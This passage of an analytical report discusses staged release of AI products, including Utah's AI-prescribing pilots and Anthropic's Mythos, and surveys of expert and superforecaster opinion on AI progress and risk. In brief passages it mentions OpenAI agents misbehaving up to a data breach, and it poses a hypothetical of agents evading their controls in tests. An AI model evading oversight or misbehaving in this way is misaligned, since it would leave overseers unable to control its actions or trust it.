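Utah lets companies apply for temporary exemptions from state law to test AI products. Nolla Health's one-year pilot began on 5 October 2026. Adults with mild or moderate acne upload photographs and answer questions about their health. The AI can then prescribe only from a list of approved topical treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

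For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, the AI issues prescriptions and physicians review them afterwards each day. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the second stage runs up to the 500th patient, while KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes Nolla's chief medical adviser as saying it covers roughly the next 500.

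The first stage can reveal mistakes before they reach anyone, but 100 patients is a small sample. Under the rule used for self-driving cars, the highest plausible error rate after *n* cases without a serious error is about 3/*n*. The last column of the table shows how often there would be no serious errors by chance if the AI made one per 1,000 patients.

| Patients without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate, with 95% confidence | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
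|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

If the first stage finds no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without a serious error, it could still be 0.6%, which would mean 600 serious errors if 100,000 people used the service. If the pilot reviews 600 patients in total and finds none, the upper limit falls only to 0.5%. Evidence would accumulate even more slowly in the last stage. If physicians checked one prescription in ten, for example, the AI would have to treat 5,000 more patients before they had checked another 500.

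These limits may be acceptable for acne creams, because most mistakes would probably do little harm, but they would be a poor basis for letting an AI prescribe a drug that can kill. Nolla says it also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations. That sample is much larger, but the test measured agreement, and the disagreements (under 4%) could all be harmless differences of opinion or include a few dangerous errors.

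### What makes a stage informative

A release stage is most useful if the people running it have decided what they want to learn. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) says the question for the state's pilots is whether a company can use AI "safely enough to merit temporary regulatory relief". This is clearer than Anthropic's aim of securing important software, but someone still has to define "safely enough".

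In another Utah pilot, a company called Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. Physicians review the first 250 requests in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce lets Legion move to monthly samples only if the physicians agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first group and more than 99% of the second.

To pass the first stage, the AI can have at most four disagreements with physicians in 250 requests. A system that physicians would disagree with 1% of the time in the long run has an 89% chance of passing, while one they would disagree with 3% of the time has a 13% chance. A pass is therefore about seven times as likely from the better system, which makes it almost as informative as the hypothetical regulators' test in the first section. A pass mark set in advance is also hard to change later, like the hypotheses in the British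 crop trials. News reports on Nolla's pilot describe its stages only by patient numbers, although the state's application form, Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, asks companies to propose benchmarks for moving to the next stage and a procedure for going back.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the pass mark. Doctronic, a company that renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, published early results in May 2026. According to Human Progress, when the AI recommended a refill, at least one of two physicians agreed 97% of the time. This figure can be well above each physician's own agreement rate. If each independently agreed 83% of the time, at least one would agree in 97% of cases, because both would disagree in about 3% (0.17 × 0.17). The American College of Physicians objected more generally that agreement rates do not by themselves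 show that an AI is safe to use without a doctor, partly because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

Independent reviewers also need to see the data. Doctronic's own physicians supplied its early results, and the state has begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Nolla's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing its pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to share de-identified data with outside auditors whom the state has vetted. Nolla remains liable if its AI harms someone. Anthropic's partners could publish whatever they wanted about Mythos, but outsiders could not repeat their work.

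Even with good data, a small trial can reveal only harms that appear at a small scale. A rash from an acne cream will usually show up within weeks in a single patient, and Nolla's patients have weekly check-ins. The main danger from Mythos was that criminals would use it, and no trial among software companies, whatever its size, could reveal that.

### Who decides when to widen access

Nolla's AI cannot prescribe without the exemption, which ends after a year unless the state extends it, so Nolla has a strong reason to provide the evidence the state wants. No law stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos to everyone, and the company decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough for a wider release. It voluntarily gave up sales, and a company that needed money more might have widened the release sooner.

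Utah's approach has had problems as well. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the state's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot from the news. In March, 11 board members asked the state to stop the pilot. None of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. The state involved board members in planning the Nolla pilot, much as NIH brought more people into its decisions after critics attacked its procedures.

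Staging also takes longer than the plans may suggest. After about three months, Doctronic was still in its first stage, with a practitioner authorising every request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of the work of measuring them for later stages. A state needs evidence on both safety and benefits to judge whether a product is worth its risks, and it could collect simple data on benefits, such as waiting times, from the start.

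### Objections to staged release

The first users in a staged release are rarely typical. Nolla's patients are adults willing to pay for an app, and Anthropic chose organisations with skilled security staff. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access. This would bring in a wider range of users and reassure testers that they would not lose access for publishing unflattering results. Such a board could have let some of Mythos's critics test it, but experts would still have had to imitate criminals, who could not safely have been given access.

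Harms that are rare or slow to develop can also pass through every stage unnoticed. The table shows that a serious error affecting one in 1,000 patients would more likely than not be absent from a group of 500. If the AI mistook an early skin cancer for acne, the pilot might end before anyone noticed. Longer stages would help, but they would also keep a useful product from people who now wait months for a dermatologist or go without. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody reports it as an incident.

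Competition is a bigger problem for staged release by companies than by a state that controls who may prescribe. A developer can hold back its model while rivals keep releasing theirs, as they did during the nine months of GPT-2's staged release. Anthropic expected similar hacking abilities to spread soon. A delay can still be worthwhile if people use it to prepare. Project Glasswing's partners could fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model, and those fixes last even if a rival catches up a month later.

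Staged release works only if the developer can reverse a stage. Anthropic runs Mythos on computers it controls, so it can withdraw access or add a filter. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can keep a copy. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened. A developer therefore has to keep the weights secure throughout the first stage. If it plans to publish them, it has to do most of the testing beforehand.

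### Waiting before internal use

Limits on outside access do not cover a developer's own use of a new model, which usually begins earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. He described the wait as an experiment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

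Fourteen days is long enough to run existing benchmarks, attack the model's safeguards and watch how its agents behave on many tasks, but far too short for a laboratory trial with novices. OpenAI took about eight weeks to trace its agents' misbehaviour from the first warning signs to the Hugging Face breach. The wait will therefore mostly catch problems that existing tests can detect. How much more it adds depends on whether a bad result would extend it and whether outsiders such as METR get access during it. If they do, both camps could test their predictions on every new model.

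## Whether expert views have moved closer since 2022

The years since 2022 have been a natural test of whether new evidence brings views on AI closer together. ChatGPT came out weeks after the Forecasting Research Institute's first tournament ended in October 2022, and many test results, products and incidents followed. Experts and superforecasters have since moved closer on how much AI will change the world. Nobody seems to have measured directly whether they have moved closer on how dangerous it is, but indirect evidence suggests that the concerned and sceptical camps are still far apart.

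### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

In the tournament, the median AI expert's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the median superforecaster's. The 169 participants also answered questions with much nearer deadlines, and by 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172. Four of these tracked AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the probabilities that each group had given to what AI systems went on to achieve:

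| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Each of the four results was between two and four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. The ratio for all four together is probably close to that for a single result, because the results are far from independent, with the same improvements in language models behind most of them. If they were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7).

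That looks like a modest reason for superforecasters to defer to experts about AI progress. Experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but their forecast was less accurate. They predicted that machines would capture 0.6 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may simply tend to expect a lot from their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

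The results are even less help in deciding whose risk estimates to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk and found correlations close to zero, so a sceptic who wanted to defer to the most accurate participants would not know whether to raise or lower their own estimate.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

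### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds. The 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. Arvind Narayanan, a leading sceptic, is one of the paper's many co-authors, which should make its results harder for sceptics to dismiss.

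For most questions, each expert gives a middle forecast and a range around it. The institute uses these to divide the total variation in the forecasts into disagreement between experts (51%) and the uncertainty each expert reports (49%). If every expert gave the same middle forecast, about half of the variation would remain.

Experts still disagree widely. A quarter of them thought that AI-discovered drugs would bring in at least half of the sales revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, and another quarter said 10% or less. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and experts and superforecasters mostly agreed. In 2022, specialists were more worried than generalists. That difference is hard to find in these answers, although most of the questions were about progress and adoption, where it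 was always weaker.

In their written explanations, the experts drew opposite conclusions from the same few years. One thought that nothing since ChatGPT's release justified expecting rapid progress by 2030. Another called progress over much the same period "qualitatively immense". A third wrote that there was wide consensus on AI's rapid evolution, while a fourth called the panel's scenario of rapid progress "unhinged".

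### The trouble with one question

That scenario has also caused difficulties. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for reality. It first reported the average answers as probabilities of 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress.

Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panellist would have answered 30% whether they were sure that 30% of colleagues would choose "slow" or only thought 30% was the best guess. The institute agreed and changed its wording.

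A second complaint was that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, including AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Panellists who expected less had no lower option, and the institute replied that they could still choose "slow" as the best match. The institute has kept using slow and rapid scenarios in its questions about risk, so the answers to those questions also depend on how people picture the scenarios.

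Wording can matter far more than this. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of some rare events. The first figure is 750,000 times the second, so a change of a few points between two surveys is meaningful only if the questions are identical.

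### One question, asked twice

The institute has repeated at least one question exactly. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, it asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average level that each group expected:

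| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 of a level to 0.17. Most of this change came from the superforecasters, who had underestimated AI by more than the experts had. Meanwhile, the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

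Whether individuals moved closer together is less clear, because the institute reports averages but not the spread around them. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The spread shrank if most of those who rose had started low and most of those who fell had started high, and widened if the reverse was true. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, which hints at convergence.

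The superforecasters used to have longer AI timelines than the experts, but theirs are now slightly shorter. The panel defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms nearly all professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The superforecasters also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2028, while the experts expect this in 2030.

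Even these forecasts may be too slow. Both groups expected that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR published a figure of three hours and six minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

### What the panel thinks about danger

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about catastrophe in May and June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures for the same years are 1%, 5% and 10%.

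These answers help show how much agreement about the speed of AI progress could narrow the dispute about its danger. If one person were certain of slow progress and another of rapid progress, but both otherwise reasoned like the median expert, their estimates for 2100 would be 2% and 10%, a fivefold difference. At the end of the 2023 study, the concerned and sceptical medians were about 170-fold apart, so removing a factor of five would still leave a gap of more than 30-fold. The comparison is rough, because the 2023 question was about an existential catastrophe and a concerned forecaster probably gives speed more weight than the median expert does. Still, it fits the 2023 study, in which the camps largely agreed about what AI would be able to do by 2100.

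The panel's answers about benefits also suggest that people can agree on a date for very capable AI and still expect completely different worlds after it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers a survey from June and July 2026. The median expert expects rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. That is more than double the recent rate, but oddly low for such capable AI. Many concerned researchers would expect either a far larger boom or a disaster.

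Experts and superforecasters give similar forecasts for smaller harms. The median expert gives a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The public's estimate is 35%. The median expert and the median superforecaster both give a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030.

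The panel and some prominent people in the field still disagree widely about larger harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the experts' overall estimate of a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe (the death of a tenth of humanity) by 2050 with an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. Extinction is a much narrower event, so the disagreement is even wider than the difference between the two figures.

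None of this shows a trend, because there are no earlier answers from the panel to compare. The surveys also closed before some of the year's most relevant evidence came out, including the Hugging Face breach in July and METR's October estimate of how far AI research had accelerated at Anthropic. Asking the same people the same questions again would be an easy way to find out whether that evidence changed their views.

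### What has happened to the 2023 cruxes

Most of the 2023 study's questions run until 2030, but at least one event that participants considered, AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, seems to have happened already. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. In December, according to the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic posted a solution, found by one of its models, to the decades-old invariant subspace problem.

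Few people expected this so soon. In 2023, the median concerned participant gave such an event a 10% chance of happening by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. In 2025, the median expert on the panel gave a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis.

Yet the participants had also said that the answer would hardly change their views of existential risk. If they were right, one of the most striking AI results of the period should have left the camps about as far apart as before.

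The other questions are mostly open. The Hugging Face breach resolved only part of the study's best question. The United States has no federal law that requires testing before deployment, and AI has not caused a disaster that killed 10,000 people.

The institute does not appear to have followed up with the 22 participants to see whether their views changed as they had predicted. The closest available evidence is its work on biological risk, described earlier, in which the median estimate did not rise after a test score that experts had expected to alarm them. This evidence is weak, but it gives no reason to trust people's predictions of how they will react.

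### Rivals who expect the same near future

Some of the best-known people on each side have looked for a quicker test and failed to find one. In April 2025, a group including former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses humans. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* appeared the same month. That July, several of the writers held a two-day workshop to look for strongly held disagreements about the next few years. They were "quite surprised when the effort failed", they wrote in a joint essay that November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

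Both sides thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website in 2029. They agreed that before 2029 AI would probably not be able to do virtually everything the best humans can do, and that the world would look much the same until then.

Their expectations differ after that. Three of the *AI 2027* writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for such AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They think AI can reach that level only by learning from real-world use, which limits the pace, while the *AI 2027* group expects progress to speed up sharply once AI automates AI research.

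This is a large part of why evidence has done so little to bring expert views closer. If both sides give a benchmark a 90% chance of being solved by 2028, solving it provides no evidence about which side is right. The same can be true of a result that surprises both sides. The joint essay predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The mathematical results of late 2026 arguably proved that wrong within about a year, but both sides had shared the prediction, so the results didn't favor either one.

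The writers named one event that would distinguish between their views. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if AI of this kind arrives and comes into use within a decade. That result may come too late for anyone to prepare, so the writers said they were working together on measures that could tell the two futures apart earlier.

They also found that they wanted many of the same policies, including transparency requirements for frontier developers, regular independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems for now, and that rapidly improving AI in secret would be dangerous. Like the two hypothetical regulators in the first section, they reached this agreement without settling how likely a catastrophe is.

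### People who changed their minds

A few prominent people have changed their views since 2022, including Narayanan and Kapoor, whose November 2026 essay with Bommasani calls AI transformative. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. That idea lets them accept the results in mathematics without expecting equally fast change elsewhere.

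The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved further. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics, a subject the 2023 participants had rated as almost uninformative. The two reactions are compatible because Patel was revising a timeline, while the participants were asked about catastrophe.

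Others who have seen the same results still expect progress to take longer. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

These are individual cases, and commentators who change their minds attract more attention than those who don't. But the cases follow the same pattern as the surveys. People who say new evidence has changed their views are mostly talking about when powerful AI will arrive. Far fewer say it has changed their view of whether powerful AI would be a disaster.

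### Why the same evidence can leave people apart

Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for the stalemate in the 2022 tournament. They argue that it would be puzzling if participants had methodically weighed clues about the distant future, but makes more sense if participants were looking for confirmation, which is easier when the right answer won't be known for decades. In support, they report that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

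The overestimate was clearly a mistake, because the organisers could check it. The other finding is more ambiguous, because someone who honestly believes AI will be harmless until it becomes very capable, and then suddenly dangerous, would also make moderate short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones.

People can also keep disagreeing without being biased. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz, 2016) shows that two people can update correctly on the same unlimited evidence and still never agree, if they are unsure how the evidence relates to the truth and start with different views about that.

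Suppose two people each think there is a 20% chance that advanced AI agents will escape human control, which is odds of one to four. Researchers then find that agents evade their controls in 6% of 1,000 tests. The first person thinks a rate like this is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, so their odds rise to one to one, or 50%. The second thinks it is twice as likely if the danger is not real, because developers who see such failures early will fix them, so their odds fall to one to eight, or about 11%. Both accepted the same result and calculated correctly, but their estimates now differ by 39 percentage points.

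To agree, the two people would need evidence about what the 6% rate means, for example whether the models that evade controls most often in tests also cause the most incidents in ordinary use. Another 10,000 tests would only measure the rate more precisely, and neither person disputes it. Repeated tests did gradually bring the two regulators in the first section closer to agreement, because both accepted the test's error rates.

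The real disputes look much more like this second case. In the 2023 study, participants disagreed about whether a finding of dangerous abilities would be alarming or reassuring. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has several more examples. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hospitals and courts still mostly rely on decades-old statistical methods, and conclude that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are costly. The AI Futures Project replies that 76% of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals, and concludes that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads.

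Both groups accept that self-driving cars took about two decades to develop, but they interpret the delay differently. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety limits how fast AI can learn in the real world. The AI Futures Project notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and takes the delay as a sign that older AI systems needed too much data and that better systems may need less.

New evidence can also lead people away from the truth for a while. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster (2008) call this "negative learning" in a paper on climate and other environmental research. In the early 1980s, better data on atmospheric chemistry led scientists to lower their estimates of how much ozone industrial chemicals would destroy. Then in 1985 a British team reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Each revision had been reasonable, but the models had not predicted this loss because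 they left out the process that turned out to matter most.

Expert views can converge without getting closer to the right answer. During 2025, the three *AI 2027* writers moved their median dates two to four years later, partly because of events since their scenario came out. This brought them slightly closer to the sceptics. By October 2026, METR had reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. If very powerful AI does arrive before 2030, the convergence in 2025 will have been towards the wrong answer.
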